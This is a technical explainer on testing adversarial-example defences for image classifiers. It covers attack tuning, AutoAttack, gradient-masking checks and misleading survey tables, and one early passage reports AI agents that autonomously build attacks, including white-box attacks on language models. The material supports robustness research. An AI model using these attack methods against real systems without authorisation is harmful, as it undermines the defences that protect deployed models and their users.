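However, even a perfect attacker would not score 100% on the real defences, because some of them are partly robust. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, has 85.4% clean accuracy in the benchmark, so an attack must bring its accuracy below half of that, 42.7%, to count as a success. Croce and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy for a TRADES network under AutoAttack. Their attacks on the test-time defences of Wu and Mao would also have counted as failures, because they left accuracy at 61.0% and 58.4%. The share of defences broken therefore understates how close the agents came to expert performance.

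A direct comparison is more informative where experts have attacked the same defence. The benchmark warns that its versions may be simplified or poorly tuned, so small differences mean little:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Best agent, March 2025 | Expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | under 1% |
| Shi and colleagues' purifier | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
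| Qian and colleagues' test-time defence | 91.3% | 64.4% | 12.6% |
| Yoon and colleagues' purifier | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 94.0% | no working attack | under 0.5% |

The agents nearly matched the experts on two of these defences and did far worse on the other four. A successful attack by an agent is as convincing as an expert's, since anyone can check the altered images against the defence and the budget, but an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. An evaluator who relied on these agents would have credited error-correcting codes with over 60% accuracy.

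Nobody appears to have published scores on this benchmark for models released in 2026. In March 2026, its results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 scores are therefore an outdated measure of what agents can do.

Work on attacking language models suggests that agents have since become much better at this kind of research. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed, programmed and tested white-box attacks in a loop without human help, and their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. This is strong evidence that software can now do creative work that Yao and colleagues had left to experts, though no one has yet shown this for image defences.

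## How strong must an attack be, and how can one tell that it failed?

An attack that suits a defence can still fail because it takes too few steps, moves too far at each step or maximises the wrong loss. A failed attack and a robust defence look the same in the results, because accuracy stays high in both cases. Evaluators therefore have to choose the attack's settings carefully and then check that it worked.

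### Steps, step size and restarts

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing for convergence by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds on more images. If it does, the original number was too small.

An attack can pass this test and still be stuck. Suppose an attacker may brighten a pixel by up to 8 units, the loss peaks at 6, and the model makes an error only between 5 and 7. PGD with a step size of 4 moves from 0 to 4 and then to 8, where the gradient sends it back to 4, and it keeps alternating between 4 and 8. Doubling the number of steps changes nothing, but with a step size of 2, PGD reaches 6 on the third step.

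Croce and Hein found this kind of stalling on real networks, where the loss of PGD with a fixed step size levelled off after a few steps, below the value that a better method reached. Their method, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since then. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. In the example above, halving the step from 4 to 2 takes the attack straight to 6.

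Restarts help when success depends on the starting point. If a random start leads to an adversarial example with probability q, the chance that at least one of r independent starts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^r. With q = 0.2, ten starts find an example 89% of the time. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier work found at least ten starting points effective. But if the gradient is useless everywhere, q is close to zero and restarts help little.

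### The loss and the number of random draws

Cross-entropy fails when a network's logits are very large, as in defensive distillation. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the *difference of logits ratio*, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −( z(y) − max{z(i) : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here y is the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the true class has the highest, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −400/800 = −0.5, so scaling up the logits cannot mask the gradient.

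The choice of loss can greatly affect how strong an attack is. On a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, APGD reduced accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67% with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with a targeted version of DLR. The loss also mattered more than the step rule across the 43 deterministic models trained for L-infinity robustness. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered their average accuracy by 4.4 points for the best fixed-step version of PGD and by 5.5 points for APGD, while replacing that version of PGD with APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

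For a randomised defence, the evaluator also has to choose the number of EOT samples. No number suits every defence, so the evaluator should increase it until accuracy stops falling.

### How many test images are enough

Most of these settings affect how close the measured accuracy comes to the true robust accuracy. The number of test images affects only how precisely the evaluator knows accuracy under the chosen attack. If the measured accuracy is p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

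1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

| Test images | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution ensemble scored 4.4 points higher than the best published CIFAR-10 model in a test on 128 images. The margin of error on its score is about 7 points, so the difference could have been due to chance even if the attack had been perfect.

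Testing two defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked images, 65 are classified correctly only under defence A and 35 only under defence B. A's accuracy is then 3 points higher, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If each defence had about 50% accuracy on its own separate set of 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.4 points, so a 3-point lead could be due to chance.

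### Accuracy against steps and against budget

Accuracy should fall and then level off when plotted against the number of attack steps. If it is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps. Even once it levels off, the evaluator should try other step sizes and losses before concluding that the attack has converged.

The loss during an attack is harder to interpret. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, and recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 images per network. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy had similar loss curves, and their gradients were about equally steady from step to step. The number of steps before the first error separated the networks better. However, a late first error can also mean that the attack is slow, and the study used only one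 small architecture and 20 steps.

A plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget starts at clean accuracy and should never rise, because a larger budget includes every alteration that a smaller one allows. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can make every image the same grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should reach 0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the plot until it does. For attacks such as PGD that use a fixed budget, they suggest a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image, which takes less computation than rerunning the attack on every image at every budget.

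### Weak attacks and gradient-free search

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between a model's measured and true performance under an attack the model's *obscurity* to that attack. A defence with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find.

To measure obscurity without relying on gradients, they used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a 1992 optimisation method. It estimates the gradient much as the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues does, except that its random patterns change every pixel by the same amount, up or down.

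Uesato and colleagues used SPSA on two defences that hid their gradients, and gradient-based attacks on two others that earlier evaluations had tested only through substitute models. They repeated the original attacks under standard conditions before running their own. Budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet:

| Defence | Accuracy, original type of attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
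|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 36% | Gradients averaged over the randomness | 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser, ImageNet | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |

The denoiser had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 black-box attacks designed without knowledge of it. Its designers' white-box test used adversarial examples generated against the classifier alone. The denoiser is a differentiable network, so an attacker only had to run PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

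With adversarial training, by contrast, PGD left 47% accuracy and SPSA left 51%, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this far from conclusive, but one would expect it if the network's gradients were useful.

A gradient-free attack can also be too weak. On an undefended ImageNet network with 75% clean accuracy, SPSA left 29% accuracy when it averaged 256 estimates per step, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. ZOO, which estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, still left 10% at the largest setting. An evaluator who used 256 estimates on a defended network could therefore mistake a lack of computation for robustness. Running the same attack on an undefended network first would reveal the problem.

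### What AutoAttack contains

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune these settings for every defence. It consists of four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest alteration that changes the label, also with nine target classes.
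- Square, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it improves the attack. It reads only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from recent papers. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that took much more computation, using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

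The following CIFAR-10 results, all at 8/255, include some of the largest gaps:

| Designers | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
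| Pang and colleagues (Max-Mahalanobis loss) | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the published figures, Zhang and Xu's model was 6 points more robust than Carmon and colleagues' model. Under AutoAttack, it was 23 points less robust, and it also fell below Mądry and colleagues' older network. AutoAttack's combination of four different attacks made these results possible, because each attack did badly on some model. Compared with the best attack on the same model, APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse, Square up to 70, FAB up to 59 and targeted DLR up to 12.

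### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. An attack designed for the k-winners-take-all defence lowered that defence's accuracy much further than AutoAttack did. Simply giving AutoAttack more computation would also have lowered it further. Square, one of AutoAttack's component attacks, left an accuracy of 20.44% when run alone with 5,000 queries and one start, but 8.0% on 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts.

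AutoAttack is also less varied when a defence has no usable gradient, because only one of its four attacks, Square, does not need gradients. Croce and Hein left FAB out when testing most randomised defences, because it stops at or just beyond the decision boundary, where a new random draw can restore the correct label. They averaged gradients over 20 draws for APGD and the loss over 20 runs for Square. They measured lower accuracy than published in all nine of their tests of randomised defences, in one case 9.92% instead of 47.6%. The version of AutoAttack now commonly used for randomised defences contains only the two APGD attacks, so it has no gradient-free check.

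Later work has found stronger attacks and new forms of masking. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review with testing software, describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. If one of the two terms in a loss based on the difference between two logits has a much larger gradient than the other, it determines the direction of nearly every step. The attack overcomes this imbalance by working on the terms separately before combining them.

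The review also covers a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who found gradient masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, at certain batch sizes, learning rates and weights on the robustness term. One diagnostic they used is the first-order stationarity condition. For an L-infinity budget ε, it estimates how much further the loss could rise:

ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇L

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose there are two pixels, the budget is 8, and the gradient is (3, −1). A change of (8, −8) gives 32 − 32 = 0, so the gradient offers no further improvement. A change of (8, 8) gives 32 − 16 = 16, so the attack has not converged. The measure needs a working gradient, however, because it is also zero when the gradient has vanished.

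Talluri's software uses a faster screening measure, based on how well a network separates classes internally. The measure ranked roughly nine in ten pairs of CIFAR-10 models in the same order as AutoAttack did. It may help researchers decide which models to test first, but it produces no adversarial examples, so it cannot replace an attack.

### Five warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur when gradient-based attacks work properly:

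- **One-step attacks beat iterative attacks.** An iterative attack can take the same single step and then improve on it, so a worse result suggests that it got stuck.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the gradients must have misled the white-box attack.
- **Unbounded attacks do not always succeed.** An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class.
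- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.** If 100,000 random points within the budget include one, a working attack should have found one too.
- **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every alteration within the smaller budget is still available.

Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because a white-box attack may succeed on more images overall and still fail on many where a black-box attack succeeds.

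These signs show that an attack has failed, but an attack can also fail without producing them. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, yet later papers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

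Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, at a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Fast gradient sign method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD with 25 EOT samples |
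|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without noise | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
| ResNet-50 with noise in the weights | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to add almost 10 points of robustness. With EOT, the noisy network was about 6 points worse than the plain one. The noise had weakened the gradients without making them useless, so the iterative attack still beat the one-step attack, as it should, even though all the attacks left accuracy too high. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but they note that even this may not reveal every case.

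### Planting adversarial examples

A more direct way to test an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) does this by modifying the defended network so that every test image has an adversarial example.

The evaluator keeps the network's inner layers and replaces the last one with a new two-class layer. For each test image, the evaluator samples some points well inside the perturbation budget and others on its edge, then trains the new layer to put the test image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. Every edge point is then an adversarial example, because it is a permitted alteration with a different label, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has failed.

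The test also records how often random search finds the planted examples, because a problem that random search solves easily is too easy to expose a weak attack. For a defence with a detector, the evaluator runs the test a second time with the detector's decisions reversed. An attack that ignores the detector will produce the same kind of image both times, so it should fail one of the runs, since the reversed detector rejects every image that the original accepts.

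The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it. Passing still does not prove robustness, because adversarial examples in the original network may be harder to find than the planted ones, whose positions depend on the new last layer.

Certification software needs tests as well. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for proving robustness.

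### Finding the fault inside an attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor and colleagues, 2021) examines an attack's path to find out why it failed. It separates faults caused by the model's loss, such as gradients that give the attack no useful direction, from faults in the attack's own procedure, and gives an automatic indicator and a remedy for each fault.

Many attacks return the last image on their path, even if only an earlier one fooled the model. This can happen when a large step carries the image through a narrow region that the model misclassifies and out the other side. The indicator for this fault is 1 if the path contains an adversarial example but the final image is not one, and 0 otherwise. The remedy is to check every image on the path and keep any that fools the model.

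Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). An evaluator could therefore choose sensible settings, run standard software and still count images as robust when the attack had succeeded on them.

### Reading a 2026 robustness claim

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) evaluate their defence with many of these checks in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The defence is a network built from oscillators, units that rotate and pull on their neighbours. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. It is a randomised defence because it starts each classification from random oscillator states.

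The headline result is 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models with 20 EOT samples. The paper also reports several other attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.63% |
| Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

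Some of these results are reassuring. Accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps, and the last doubling, from 50 to 100 steps, lowers it by only 0.41 points. The attack code also works on closely related networks, since the same AutoAttack test reduced accuracy to 0.03% when the oscillators had four dimensions instead of two.

Habibi and colleagues also point out that Square, which uses no gradients, did worse than AutoAttack, and that Square doing better would be a classic sign of gradient masking. This is weaker evidence against masking than it seems, because gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against randomised models, as Carlini and colleagues note.

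In the last row of the table, images made on a different, undefended network broke this defence more often than white-box attacks that used its own gradients, which is a warning sign. The share of images that each attack broke, calculated as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, is about 16.2% for the transferred images and 10.2% for AutoAttack. At least 6% of the test images therefore have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

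Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the AutoAttack figure as a worst case. They say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. Their defence's accuracy under attack should therefore be quoted as at most 70.59%. If an image counts as broken when either attack breaks it, the accuracy would be between about 60.4% and 70.6%, depending on how much the two sets of broken images overlap. The paper lists 73.71% and 75.28% for two leading adversarially trained networks under the standard AutoAttack, so the new defence appears to beat them only if one ignores the transfer attack.

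The "±0.76" on the paper's headline result is the standard deviation across five separately trained networks, all tested with the same attack, so it does not cover this uncertainty.

The paper omits several informative tests, including an unbounded attack and a plot of accuracy against attack budget. It reports a score of 76.81% for a version without random starting states, which suggests that randomness is not the main source of the score. Evaluators could attack that version with all four parts of the standard AutoAttack. They could also make adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network and test them on the defended network. The four-dimensional network has almost no robustness and resembles the defended network far more closely than a ResNet-50 does.

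## How do survey tables of defence claims mislead?

People who need a defence often start with a survey that lists published methods and their scores. The compilers usually copy each score from the paper that introduced the defence, so every row rests on a different attack, chosen and run by the defence's own designers. The papers accepted at ICLR in 2018 show what this does to a ranking, because Athalye and colleagues re-tested them. A survey of six of these defences, compiled from the original claims, could have looked like this:

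| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | over 60% |
| Adversarial training | 47% |
| PixelDefend | 46% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% |

Here are the same rows in the order of their accuracy after re-evaluation:

| Defence | Reported | Re-evaluated | Change of place |
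|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47% | 47% | 3rd to 1st |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 1st to 2nd |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% | 6th to 3rd |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | stays 4th |
| Input transformations | over 60% | 0% | 2nd to joint last |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | 5th to joint last |

The two leading defences reverse order, with adversarial training starting 33 points behind thermometer encoding and ending 17 points ahead. Cascade adversarial training, a variant by Na and colleagues, climbs three places although its accuracy hardly changes. Athalye and colleagues attribute its modest claimed accuracy to the strong attack that Na and colleagues used, so a sound evaluation helped put it at the bottom of the first table.

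Someone compiling the table carefully could have lowered the top figure, 80%, without running any attack. The thermometer encoding paper also reports 67% accuracy on adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, so its own results supported a claim of at most 67%.

### Different budgets, norms and datasets

The re-evaluated table is not a fair ranking either, because it lists accuracies measured at different perturbation budgets. The 15% for cascade adversarial training was measured at a budget of 0.015, about half the 0.031 used for adversarial training's 47%. At 0.015, adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy, so the gap between the two at that budget is at least 55 points, rather than the 32 in the table.

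Budgets can differ much more than this. Tramèr collected the claims of 14 detectors, including these three for CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm. His last column gives the accuracy of the best known classifier at half the detector's budget, which his theorem makes the right comparison:

| Detector | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy, with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
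| Ma and Liu | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Ma and Liu's detector looks best by 15 points if the table omits the budget column. Once the budget is included, the boldest claim is for Li and colleagues' generative classifier, at 36 points above the best classifier, compared with 11 for Ma and Liu. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the generative classifier's accuracy to under 5%.

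The norms also differ, since Guo and colleagues used an L2 budget for their input transformations and the other five defence papers used an L-infinity one. Athalye and colleagues describe the L2 budget in their text as a root-mean-square change of 0.05, or 0.01 in Guo and colleagues' own units, but list it as 0.005 in their summary table. One of these figures is presumably a misprint, which a later survey could repeat.

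Survey tables also mislead when they rank results from different datasets. Such a table would put Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy after re-evaluation, above adversarial training, which kept 47%, even though the first figure is for MNIST and the second is for CIFAR-10, a much harder task on which Defense-GAN's designers did not claim robustness. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy, but that figure is for an L-infinity budget and Defense-GAN's is for an L2 budget, so even these two results on the same dataset do not settle which defence is better.

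### Percentages of different things

The 32.8% for random resizing and padding counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, while the other rows count the whole test set. Athalye and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 78% for the same type of network. If that applied here, the defence's accuracy under attack on the whole test set would be 0.328 × 78%, or about 26%, and the table would overstate it by about seven points relative to the other rows.

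Ranking defences by attack success rate can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy under attack. Suppose defence A has 95% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on 45% of the images that A classified correctly. Defence B has 85% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 40%. B looks better by success rate, but A correctly classifies 52.3% of all images under attack (0.95 × 55%), compared with 51% for B (0.85 × 60%).

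Detection rates are hard to compare with accuracy. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), a widely known early survey, reports that Li and Li's detector caught more than 85% of adversarial images and that Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a table with one column for "performance", the detector would look much better. But the 85% doesn't account for the clean images that the detector rejects. In Carlini and Wagner's test on CIFAR-10, it rejected nearly all of them.

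The two kinds of score can be far apart, as they were for a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed. Ma and colleagues, who designed the detector, tried an attack that took it into account and reported that the attack never succeeded, which a survey might record as 100% robustness. They told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant the detector as a defence. Athalye and colleagues then made high-confidence adversarial examples that ignored the detector. These reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% at a budget of 0.015, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

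### Attack names without settings

Many tables have one column per attack, headed only with the attack's name. *Trans-defense* (2025), which proposes a network that removes perturbations before classification, compares defences under FGSM, PGD, MIFGSM and BIM, and reports 98.37% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. If a survey copies this figure without the budget, the number of steps and the part of the system under attack, its readers cannot tell whether the defence is better than Mądry and colleagues' defence, which scored 89.3%. A PGD attack with a tiny budget, or one aimed at the classifier without its denoiser, would appear under the same heading.

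The number of columns also makes the tests look more varied than they are. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in small steps, PGD usually adds a random start, and MIFGSM adds momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. All four follow the sign of the gradient, so a defence that masks its gradients can do well in every column.

Authors then often count the columns in which their defence comes first. *E-SMAD* (2026), a November 2026 paper on a defence that combines several networks, compares it with earlier methods on three datasets under four attacks. It bases its claim of the strongest overall robustness on having the lowest attack success rate in most cases. An invented example shows the problem with this way of counting:

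| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attack success rate | 5% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| B, attack success rate | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |

Defence A scores better than defence B in three of the four attack columns, but an attacker who tries all four attacks breaks at least 90% of A's images. The same attacker may break as few as 30% of B's images, depending on how much the four sets of broken images overlap.

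The choice of defences to compare against also matters. The defences compared with *E-SMAD* include ADP, an ensemble-diversity method whose accuracy under attack Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0% in 2020. Beating ADP under standard attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because ADP's score under those attacks had been misleading.

### Attacks that ignored the defence, and refutations that came later

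Tramèr found that the vast majority of the 14 detector papers he examined reported no adaptive attacks. These papers showed that a detector caught certain fixed attacks and concluded that it would catch others. A table that leaves out whether the attacker knew about the defence makes these results look equal to those of a thorough white-box evaluation.

The high-level guided denoiser is an example from outside that group. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 0% when Uesato and colleagues attacked the whole system. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) describes the denoiser's purpose as making a model "immune against white-box and black-box adversarial attacks" and mentions no attack that defeats it.

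Refutations are easy to miss because they appear in other papers, often years later, and the original paper usually stays unchanged. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes feature squeezing as highly accurate with minimal false positives, without mentioning any doubts about these results. Three years earlier, Tramèr had shown that feature squeezing's detection results on ImageNet implied a more robust classifier than any then known.

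A more recent example is DiffPure, a purification defence. According to Liu and Wei, the original paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the gradient method behind this figure can overstate robust accuracy, and later attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy far below it. A survey that takes its numbers only from original papers would still list 70.64%.

### Missing clean accuracy

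If a table omits clean accuracy, readers can't see how much a defence reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. They also lose a simple check on the attack, since robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy.

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports results that violate this limit. On CIFAR-100, its own purifier, MAEP, and the earlier DISCO both have higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. The paper suggests that the purifiers mainly learn to turn adversarial images into clean ones, and that robust accuracy above clean accuracy may be a real theoretical optimum.

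The explanation may be right about what the purifiers learn, but it concerns accuracy on one set of altered images, not robust accuracy. For some images, the attack must have replaced an input that the system got wrong with one that it got right. Counting the unaltered image as one of the attacker's options would have lowered the reported figure. A reader who sees both clean and robust accuracy can spot the problem, but a survey that copied only the robust accuracy would present it as the two purifiers' greatest strength.

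### Why weak testing wins

A weak attack can only raise a defence's score, so sorting a survey table by reported accuracy favours the defences that their designers tested least thoroughly. Random errors would matter less, since they would raise some scores and lower others.

Consider an invented example with ten defences, A to J. Each has 90% clean accuracy and a true robust accuracy of 40%, so adversarial examples exist for the other 50% of test images. The ten teams use attacks of different quality. If an attack finds a share s of the images that can be broken, the measured accuracy is

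40% + (1 − s) × 50%

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of breakable images found | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Reported accuracy | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 42.5% | 40% |

All ten defences have a true robust accuracy of 40%, yet the table ranks A first and J last, 45 points apart. The weaker the attack used to test a defence, the higher it ranks. If J's team raised the defence's true robust accuracy to 58% and tested it just as thoroughly, J would still rank sixth, behind five defences that are still at 40%.

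Publication can make this worse. Suppose reviewers accept only papers that report more than 50%, so A to F appear in print but G to J do not. A survey of the published defences would average about 69%, and nothing in it would show that the true figure was 40%, even if the compiler copied every number correctly. Including more published papers would not help, because the missing results are from the teams that tested most carefully.

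Real defences differ in true robustness as well as in how well their designers tested them, so actual rankings carry some information about robustness. But the ICLR 2018 results show that the effect of testing can be larger than the differences between defences. Thermometer encoding lost 50 percentage points of accuracy when the attack improved, which is more than the 47% accuracy that adversarial training kept under attack.

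### What four surveys record

An audit of four sources from 2018 to 2026 shows how much of the necessary information reaches the reader. Sen (2026), in *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence*, compares defences in a book chapter that also introduces quantum computing. Tramèr's paper is mainly about a theorem but includes a survey of detector claims. Akhtar and Mian have a table of attacks and describe defences in prose. Chakraborty and colleagues also tabulate only attacks, so their line in the table below covers the nine headings under which they discuss defences. The numbers show how many entries state each item:

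| Source | Entries | Dataset | Norm | Budget | Attacker's knowledge | Adaptive test | Successful attack on the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and Mian, 2018 | 12 attacks | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018 | 9 headings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Tramèr, 2022 | 16 claims | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sen, 2026 | 5 types of defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

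Only Tramèr's table gives enough information to identify the claims. It has 16 rows for 14 detectors because two have claims on two datasets. He left out papers that reported only the area under the ROC curve. His table has no column for adaptive tests, which he discusses only in the text.

Chakraborty and colleagues give no accuracy figure for any of the nine entries, but they call one method, NULL labelling, "the most effective defense against the adversarial attacks to date". It trains the classifier to put altered images in an extra class, aiming to stop adversarial examples made on other models. Akhtar and Mian group it with the similar defence by Grosse and colleagues, which caught none of the attacks designed by people who knew about it. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe Defense-GAN as "quite effective", but they do not cite the attack on it that Athalye and colleagues had published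 earlier the same year. The survey does report successful attacks on four of the nine entries, including defensive distillation.

Akhtar and Mian's table rates the strength of each attack with asterisks, "based on the impression from the reviewed literature". Their discussion of defences is more useful. They give the dataset and budget for Mądry and colleagues' results, report that Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet, a defence that rejects or repairs unusual images, and note that one study of JPEG compression had not tried stronger attacks. They conclude that new defences should come with an estimate of how well they resist obvious countermeasures.

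Sen's table lists the principle, strengths and limitations of each type of defence. In it, Sen usefully warns that gradient masking gives "false security" and that adaptive attacks can break defensive distillation. But the table lists gradient masking as a separate type of defence, although Sen attributes distillation's apparent success to it in the text. Adversarial training and robust optimisation also have separate rows, although Sen describes both as minimising the worst-case loss and cites Mądry and colleagues for each. The only limitation listed for input transformations is a loss of accuracy. A reader of the table alone would miss the more important limitation, given in the text, that attackers can design attacks to get past the transformations.

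### Surveys that run the experiments again

A survey can test the defences itself instead of copying scores. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) reviews detectors and includes an experimental comparison. Using the same datasets, budgets and attacks for every detector removes many of the differences described above, but a detector that happens to resist those particular attacks still has an advantage. The comparison therefore also needs attacks adapted to each detector.

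Croce and Hein's re-evaluation of more than 50 defences used AutoAttack, which combines attacks that fail in different ways. In a table of evaluation studies, Talluri calls it the "gold standard" and gives it the highest of three ratings for reproducibility, which requires public code, data and settings. The table also names the baseline each study used and notes limits such as "CIFAR only". These details help a reader decide which results to check and whether they can practically do so. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found complete source code for only four of the nine defences they studied.

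### What survey tables do well

Tables without scores can be very good guides to a field. Carlini and colleagues list the 46 defence papers behind their *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark by title and year. Some of these defences were broken long ago, but including them does no harm because the list only shows which ideas people have tried and where to find them. Akhtar and Mian's classification is useful for the same reason. It separates defences that change the training or the input, those that change the network, and those that add an external model, and it divides the last two groups into full defences and detectors.

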